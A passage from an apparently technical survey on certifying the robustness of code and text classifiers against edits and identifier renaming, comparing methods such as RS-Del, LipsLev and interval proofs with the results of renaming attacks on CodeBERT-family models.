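LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds for each news text, while trying every possible single edit took 29 seconds. But 29 seconds is acceptable for an important input, and the exhaustive check certified many more texts. LipsLev is most useful at two or more edits, where the exhaustive check ran out of time, but it certified few texts at that distance except on fake news.

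LipsLev cannot yet certify CodeBERT and similar models. Its formula does not cover attention, and no single G holds for a transformer over all inputs without changes to the architecture. Tokenizers are another problem, because one new character can change how the text around it splits into tokens.

### What program rewrites cost in edits

None of these papers tested source code, but we can count the edits a rewrite needs. The counts below treat each name, number, operator, bracket and keyword as one token. The third column gives the lowest deletion rate, in whole percent, at which RS-Del could certify that many arbitrary edits if the vote were unanimous and free of sampling error.

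| Rewrite | Token edits | Deletion rate needed (%) | Tokens left of 200, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming `nbits` and `inverse` in the C function | 4 | 85 | 30 |
| Swapping `a = f(x);` and `b = g(y);` | 6 | 90 | 20 |
| Inserting `if (0) { x = 1; }` | 10 | 94 | 12 |
| Renaming a variable that occurs 12 times | 12 | 95 | 10 |
| The last two together | 22 | 97 | 6 |

CERT-ED's median radii of two to eight words would cover at most the first two rewrites. LipsLev's radius of one or two characters would cover an extra semicolon, which is an empty statement in C, but not `if (0) { x = 1; }`, which has 17 characters.

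RS-Del's 137-byte certificate may not carry over to single functions, because it relies on deleting 99.5% of the input. That would leave an average of ten bytes from a 2,000-byte function, whereas a typical file in Sleipnir2 still has more than 1,000. A radius of 137 bytes would otherwise be enough for both example edits, since replacing a five-letter name with another in 12 places takes at most 60 byte edits and inserting the dead statement takes 17.

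The number of edits also depends on the tokenizer. If the old name is one token and the new name splits into three, renaming 12 occurrences can take 36 edits instead of 12.

A lower voting threshold could help if only one kind of error matters. If a detector called a function defective whenever at least 5% of the votes were for "defective", the largest possible radius for that label at 90% deletion would rise from 6 to 28 tokens. The label "not defective" could not then be certified. It is unknown whether a model could still detect defects from a tenth of the tokens.

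### Edits that matter and edits that do not

Edit distance counts all edits equally, whatever they do to the program. Most sequences within a few edits of a function are not valid programs, since deleting one bracket usually stops it from compiling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates cover broken files, and argue that this only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. The guarantee remains sound, but broken files can prevent a function from being certified, just as half-renamed programs can in interval proofs.

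A more serious objection for defect detection is that a single edit can change the correct label. Substituting `i <= n` for `i < n`, for example, can make a loop read past the end of an array. If a certificate with a radius of one covers the correct version, the defective version must receive the same label, so at least one of the two labels is wrong. A perfect defect detector therefore cannot have a certificate for any function that is one edit away from a function with a different correct label. This is less of a problem for malware detection, because a few random byte changes rarely turn a harmless program into malware.

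Rewrites that don't change a program's behavior can still be a large edit distance from the original. An attacker can rename a frequently used variable or insert a long block of dead code with almost no effort, and either change can exceed any practical certified radius.

Larger elements reduce this mismatch. In another experiment on Sleipnir2, Huang and colleagues deleted whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius was 137 instructions, with an accuracy of 96.8%. For source code, the elements could be whole statements, so the dead `if` statement would count as one edit and moving a statement would count as two. Renaming would add no edits if every name were first replaced with the same neutral token. At 90% deletion, a certificate could then cover any number of consistent renamings and up to six changes to statements.

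This combination has its own drawbacks. Each variant of a 20-statement function would keep an average of two statements. Numbered placeholders would keep the variables distinct, but inserting a statement that introduces a new name could change the numbers in every later statement. The change from `<` to `<=` would still count as one edit.

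## How tight the certificates are, what they cost and what they leave out

ENBECOME is the only one of these certification methods that its developers tested on source code, and its proof is invalid. The sound certificates are for models that process text, images or program binaries. The table compares the main methods, except A3T, which trains robust models but does not certify them. The last column gives the accuracy lost on unchanged inputs, in percentage points.

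| Method | Input tested | Changes covered | Guarantee | Largest model tested | Model calls per input | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Jia and colleagues) | English text | Any number of words, up to eight alternatives each | Deterministic | Small convolutional network or LSTM | About 2 | 8 (film reviews) |
| ARC | Film reviews | A few listed insertions, deletions and substitutions | Deterministic | LSTM | About 4, on intervals (100 words, three deletions) | 2–4 |
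| Linear bounds (Liu and colleagues) | English text | One word's embedding, within a ball | Deterministic | Six-layer transformer | One proof, refined repeatedly | None |
| Exhaustive check | English text | Any finite list | Exact | Small character network | One per permitted version | None |
| LipsLev | English text | One or two character edits | Deterministic | One convolutional layer | 1 | 19–26 (film-review sentences) |
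| RanMASK | English text | Any change to a few words | Statistical, with an unproved factor | RoBERTa | 5,000 | 5 (news) |
| RS-Del | Windows binaries | Any edits, up to a number of bytes | Statistical | MalConv | 5,000 | 2 or 12, by dataset |
| ENBECOME | Source code | A few renamed identifiers | Proof invalid | CodeLlama | 100 | Up to 4 |
| Removing all names | Source code | Every consistent renaming | Exact | Code-search model with 7 billion parameters | 1 | 2–28 (code search) |

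RanMASK's loss compares hiding 90% of the words with hiding 40%. The loss from removing names refers to a ranking score, explained below.

Counting model calls can understate the computation a certificate needs. For a network with *l* layers of width *w*, the certified-robustness survey *SoK* says that the computation for an interval proof is proportional to *lw*², as it is for an ordinary run. For linear bounds and zonotopes it is proportional to *lw*³, and for smoothing with *S* variants, to *S* × *lw*². At CodeBERT's width of 768, one linear-bound proof would therefore take about as much arithmetic as several hundred runs, before counting attention.

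Smoothing can also run on more modest hardware. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the runs are independent, so a developer can spread them over many processors, each with only enough memory to hold the model. Bound propagation needs more memory, which limits the size of the model.

### Measuring tightness from both sides

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a wider gap between those two leaves it less certain. The gap was less than one point for the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues but 26 points for ARC's LSTM with its largest specification. A wide gap does not show whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

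An attack that always found a counterexample when one existed would close the gap from above, and *SoK* notes that it would amount to complete verification. Closing the gap from below also has a limit, according to the survey. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network. Training can still produce networks on which a fast method is tight.

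Certified accuracies for different perturbation spaces cannot be ranked against each other. RS-Del certified 91% of one set of files against 128 byte edits, and ARC certified 72.5% of film-review sentences against two deletions and two synonym substitutions. These figures do not show which method is tighter, because the inputs, models and permitted changes all differ.

Two certificates can be compared when one covers every change that the other covers. A certificate for 12 token edits covers renaming a variable that occurs 12 times, provided that both names are single tokens, but no renaming certificate covers an inserted token. Converting one certificate into another can lose much of the coverage. For example, Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting between distance measures implies that a Euclidean ball of radius 0.32 around a 256-number embedding contains only a box in which each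 number may change by 0.02.

A certificate's value also depends on which inputs its region contains. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Verification* that smaller balls around embedded sentences were easier to verify but contained fewer of the sentences that the guarantee should cover. A verifier could therefore succeed on nearly every ball while covering almost no real text. Regions built around actual rephrasings were easier to verify and contained more of the sentences that should be covered. For code, this favours specifications that list actual names over those based on distances in embedding space.

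### How much the upper limit depends on the attack

Wen, Hu and colleagues, in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, compared seven ways of searching for harmful names. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: vulnerability detection, clone detection, code classification and identifying a program's author. They counted success only on programs the model had labelled correctly, so one can calculate the accuracy that remains after an attack.

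The following results are for CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, where its ordinary accuracy was 64.0%. All four searches chose from names similar to the original. Beam search is a greedy search that keeps the two best candidates at each step instead of one.

| Search | Attack success (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Greedy search | 54.6 | 29.1 |
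| Beam search | 54.9 | 28.8 |

Running only MHM would have put the upper limit ten points too high. No search was best everywhere. On GraphCodeBERT, the genetic algorithm succeeded against 75.9% of the programs and greedy search against 58.0%, but greedy search did better on CodeBERT. The genetic algorithm also needed about six times as many model calls as greedy search on average.

Different searches succeed against different programs, so combining them lowers the limit further. In vulnerability detection, averaged over the three models, the genetic algorithm succeeded against 64.7% of the programs, beam search against 62.2%, and the two together against 82.3%. The models' average accuracy was 63%, so accuracy under attack falls from about 22% with the genetic algorithm alone to about 11% with both. If a method had a certified accuracy of 10%, it could be missing more than half of the robust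 labels under the 22% limit, but at most about a tenth under the 11% limit.

The list of replacement names is part of the specification, so the attack and the certificate must use the same list. Wen and colleagues tried three lists. The first contained the 30 names most similar to the original, the second contained the 90 names that changed the embedding of the whole program least, and the third contained random strings. Greedy search had an average success rate over all tasks of 45.1% with the first list and 51.0% with the second, although the second list was longer, which may explain part of the difference. Random strings raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 56.0% to 72.5% in code classification but lowered it from 16.8% to 5.6% in clone detection.

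An attack also needs to target the model under test, because only about 21% to 41% of the programs that fooled one model in these experiments also fooled another. A ready-made set of attacked programs therefore gives a much weaker upper limit than a fresh attack. This problem affects smoothed classifiers such as ENBECOME if the attacked programs come from their base models. New attacks on models retrained on successful attacks still succeeded 37% of the time on average.

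### What intervals can and cannot prove

A better attack can lower the upper limit, but can a better network always raise the lower one? For interval proofs, much depends on how the network computes its output. Consider two formulas:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x).

The two formulas describe the same function, which is 1 for negative x, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x between −1 and 1, the output lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this range for the first formula but [−1, 2] for the second.

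Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function with tight IBP bounds. On every box in the region, the lower and upper bounds that IBP computes for the network are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. So if IBP cannot verify a robust network, there is another network that computes nearly the same function and that IBP can verify almost as well as an exact method could.

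The proof by Baader and colleagues cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps the interval for each slice within the slice's height, so the errors cannot accumulate. But the theorem does not limit the size of the network, and a grid with only two points per coordinate of a 300-number embedding has 2³⁰⁰ points. The paper also does not give a way to find such a network by training.

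*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves two negative results. The first concerns networks with one hidden layer that classify points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with alternating labels. The goal is to prove that each label is constant within a distance α of its point. For any α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Some one-hidden-layer networks are in fact robust on these points, so the limitation is in the proof method.

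The second result covers ReLU networks of any depth. For every network that classifies a certain set of three points on a line, there is a valid specification that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, where one chooses the tolerance first and then a network to suit it. Here the network is already fixed, and one can choose regions so close to the points where the label changes that the intervals are too wide.

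Neither negative result rules out interval certificates for renaming, because a developer can fix the list of names before training. A network that gives variable names no weight would pass every such proof, but it is hard to find one that uses names and still passes.

### The ceiling on a smoothed radius

The number of variants sampled limits the radius that smoothing can certify, even if every vote is correct. With α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on the label's share of 0.933 for 100 variants and 0.9993 for 10,000. For images with Gaussian noise, this raises the largest possible radius from 1.5σ to 3.2σ, so 100 times as many runs roughly double the radius.

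When names are hidden, the radius soon stops growing. Suppose a function has 40 names and each variant shows four of them. The table gives how many renamings the sound rule p − D > 1/2 certifies, again with α = 0.001.

| Share of votes for the label | 100 variants | 1,000 variants | 10,000 variants | Exact share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

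The certificate cannot cover seven renamings because at least one of the changed names would appear in 55% of the variants. Below that limit, the certified radius depends more on how consistently the model predicts the same label across variants than on the number of samples. A label with 80% of the votes gets half the maximum radius, regardless of how many variants are sampled.

Showing fewer names raises the ceiling. With one visible name out of 40, a unanimous vote can certify up to 19 renamings.

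### Removing all names

If the model's input has a numbered placeholder in place of every name that the specification allows to change, no consistent renaming can affect the predicted label. The model's robust accuracy under renaming then equals its ordinary accuracy, and no separate proof is needed.

Any certificate for a model that sees names should therefore be compared with the accuracy of a model that doesn't. Suppose a model without names labels 61% of functions correctly. Renaming can't change its output, so its certified accuracy is also 61%. If a model with names labels 62% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 40%, it is one point more accurate on unchanged programs, but its certified accuracy is 21 points lower. A renaming certificate is useful only if the model keeps enough of the accuracy that removing names would lose.

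*CLARC* measures this loss in the most detail, for code search in C and C++. A model receives a description and ranks functions by how well they match it. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The benchmark replaces names with placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b`.

A model trained on ordinary code may do badly on placeholders simply because it has rarely seen them. The fairer comparison is between two retrained versions, one trained and tested with original names and the other with placeholders. The researchers retrained CodeT5+, a small model from 2023, and OASIS, a newer code-search model.

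| What the function uses | CodeT5+, original names | CodeT5+, placeholders | OASIS, original names | OASIS, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only standard functions and types | 76.5 | 72.7 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Custom types | 67.0 | 38.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Helper functions | 41.9 | 20.4 | 57.5 | 37.3 |

Removing the original names lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on self-contained functions and by 20 to 28 points on the others. Retraining made OASIS worse on functions with custom types. Even without retraining, OASIS lost 19 points on these functions, scoring 88.3 with original names and 68.9 with placeholders.

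These losses probably overstate the effect of protecting against renamed variables alone, because the benchmark also replaces the names of functions, types and macros. A specification for local variables would leave `FFTContext` and `av_malloc` visible in the C function from the first section. However, the losses may understate the effect on searches by name, because the benchmark's descriptions deliberately avoid identifier names. Developers often search for a name they half remember, and removing names would make such searches much harder.

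The choice of placeholder also matters. Nomic-emb-code, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 91.6 on functions with custom types. Without retraining, its score fell to 67.7 with placeholders and to 48.2 with random names. The researchers suggest that a placeholder like `var_b` helps because it still shows that the name belongs to a variable.

Removing names may reduce accuracy less on labelling tasks. In defect detection, CodeBERT lost only 1.2 points under ENBECOME's heaviest edits. If removing all names lowered its accuracy by the same amount, a certified model that kept the names could gain at most 1.2 points of ordinary accuracy over one that removed them.

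*Face/Off*, the evaluation framework in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, could help measure the true loss. One test replaces names with placeholders to measure the loss of useful information. Another replaces them with names from a program with a different label, which adds the harm from misleading information.

CREAM, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, is designed to keep the useful information in names while removing their misleading effect. It trains a model to estimate that effect and subtracts the estimate from the prediction. For defect detection with CodeBERT, this improved results by 8.3% on randomly renamed programs and by 0.9% on the original ones. CREAM gives no guarantee of robustness to renaming, because its output still depends on the names.

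The code-normalisation project *UNICODE*, from December 2025, replaces all identifiers with placeholders and then uses a large language model to generate meaningful names from the context. The developer trains the code model on the resulting programs. Even if the placeholder step produces the same text for every consistent renaming, the language model must also generate the same names each time. Otherwise, two copies of one program could receive different names and different labels.

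Its developers report that it was the best defence in 82% of their comparisons. How much it lowers accuracy is unclear, because they released only one accuracy figure per model and task, such as 63.76% for CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, without saying whether the programs had their original or normalised names.

### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet imply security and may even create a false sense of it, mainly because a certificate shows how far an input is from a change of label, not whether the label is right. Researchers can count only correct predictions because they have the right labels for their test sets, but users of a deployed model don't have those labels to check against.

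Suppose a defect detector labels 62 of 100 functions correctly, and a method certifies 40 of the correct labels and 20 of the wrong ones. Its certified accuracy is 40%, but the user sees 60 certificates, a third of which are for wrong labels. Developers could show this by also reporting the share of certified labels that are correct.

A program modified by an attacker can also receive a certificate. But if the attacker changed the label by renaming four identifiers, a sound certificate for the new program can cover at most three renamings, because a larger one would include the original program, which has a different label. The certificate's value therefore depends on whether attackers would rename more than three identifiers.

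An attacker can rename more identifiers than the certified radius covers, and renaming all seven in a function takes little more effort than renaming one. In images, a larger change is usually easier to see, so the radius gives some indication of the risk of detection. For code, the choice of names, which the radius does not measure, may matter more for detection than their number. In a small test by Wen and colleagues, three developers recognised random names as abnormal at least 97% of the time, but names similar to the original only 6% to 10% of the time.

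According to Cullen and colleagues, certificates can also help attackers, who learn from them where not to search. If a function has a certificate for three renamings, an attacker can skip the 35 billion programs within that radius and start with four renamings. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Software quality is also a concern. Cullen and colleagues call for shared, open implementations that others can audit, like those for privacy guarantees. Audits could catch errors like the one in the printed procedures for RanMASK and ENBECOME, which return a radius that is too high by one.

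The main reply is that a partial guarantee is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but expect users to mistake a limited guarantee for a general one. A sound certificate rules out every attack within its specification, including those found by search methods not yet invented, which no amount of testing can do. This is especially useful for ordinary maintenance, where a programmer might rename one or two variables without trying to fool anyone. Against an attacker, the certificate helps only if the attacks it doesn't rule out are harder to carry out.

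A renaming certificate does not cover attacks that insert dead code or reorder statements, and these attacks are often easy. Removing names from the code does not prevent them either.

A specification can also permit too much by allowing renamings that break a function's callers, as well as those that cause hidden name collisions. In Python, a caller may pass an argument by name, as in `connect(timeout=5)`. Renaming the parameter `timeout` throughout the function breaks this call, although the function looks consistent on its own.

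Casadio and colleagues describe a similar problem in text. They wanted to verify that a chatbot recognises questions about whether it is human. When they asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase such a question, it produced one about enjoying conversation instead. Including that sentence in the verified region would certify the wrong behaviour. This problem is easier to avoid in code, because compilers and program analysis can reject many invalid changes before certification begins.

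### Code generation has no single label

Certifying a classifier means showing that its label stays the same, but a model that writes programs has no such label. Requiring identical text would be too strict, because renaming `count` to `total` in a prompt should usually change the name in the generated program too. Requiring identical behaviour would be more sensible, but no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs.

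*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that small changes to the input often lead code generators to produce incorrect programs, and proposes a framework for training more robust models. Robust training alone does not prove that any particular change is harmless. Priami's GenOS offers a certificate for the probability of each outcome, but he tested it only on a small example.

A developer could also turn generation into a labelling task by running fixed tests on each generated program and recording whether it passes. Suppose the prompt contains seven identifiers, and the developer randomly hides all but one before each run. Renaming one identifier changes what the model sees only when that identifier is the visible one, which happens in one run in seven on average. In all other runs, the chance of producing a passing program is the same. The renaming can lower the pass rate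 by at most 1/7, or 14.3 percentage points, so a true pass rate of 90% would stay above 75%.

This guarantee would apply to the rate, so an individual program could still fail. It would also depend on the tests, which may miss errors, and on how well the generator works with hidden names. To check a single program, the developer can run the same tests on the output, whatever names the prompt contained.
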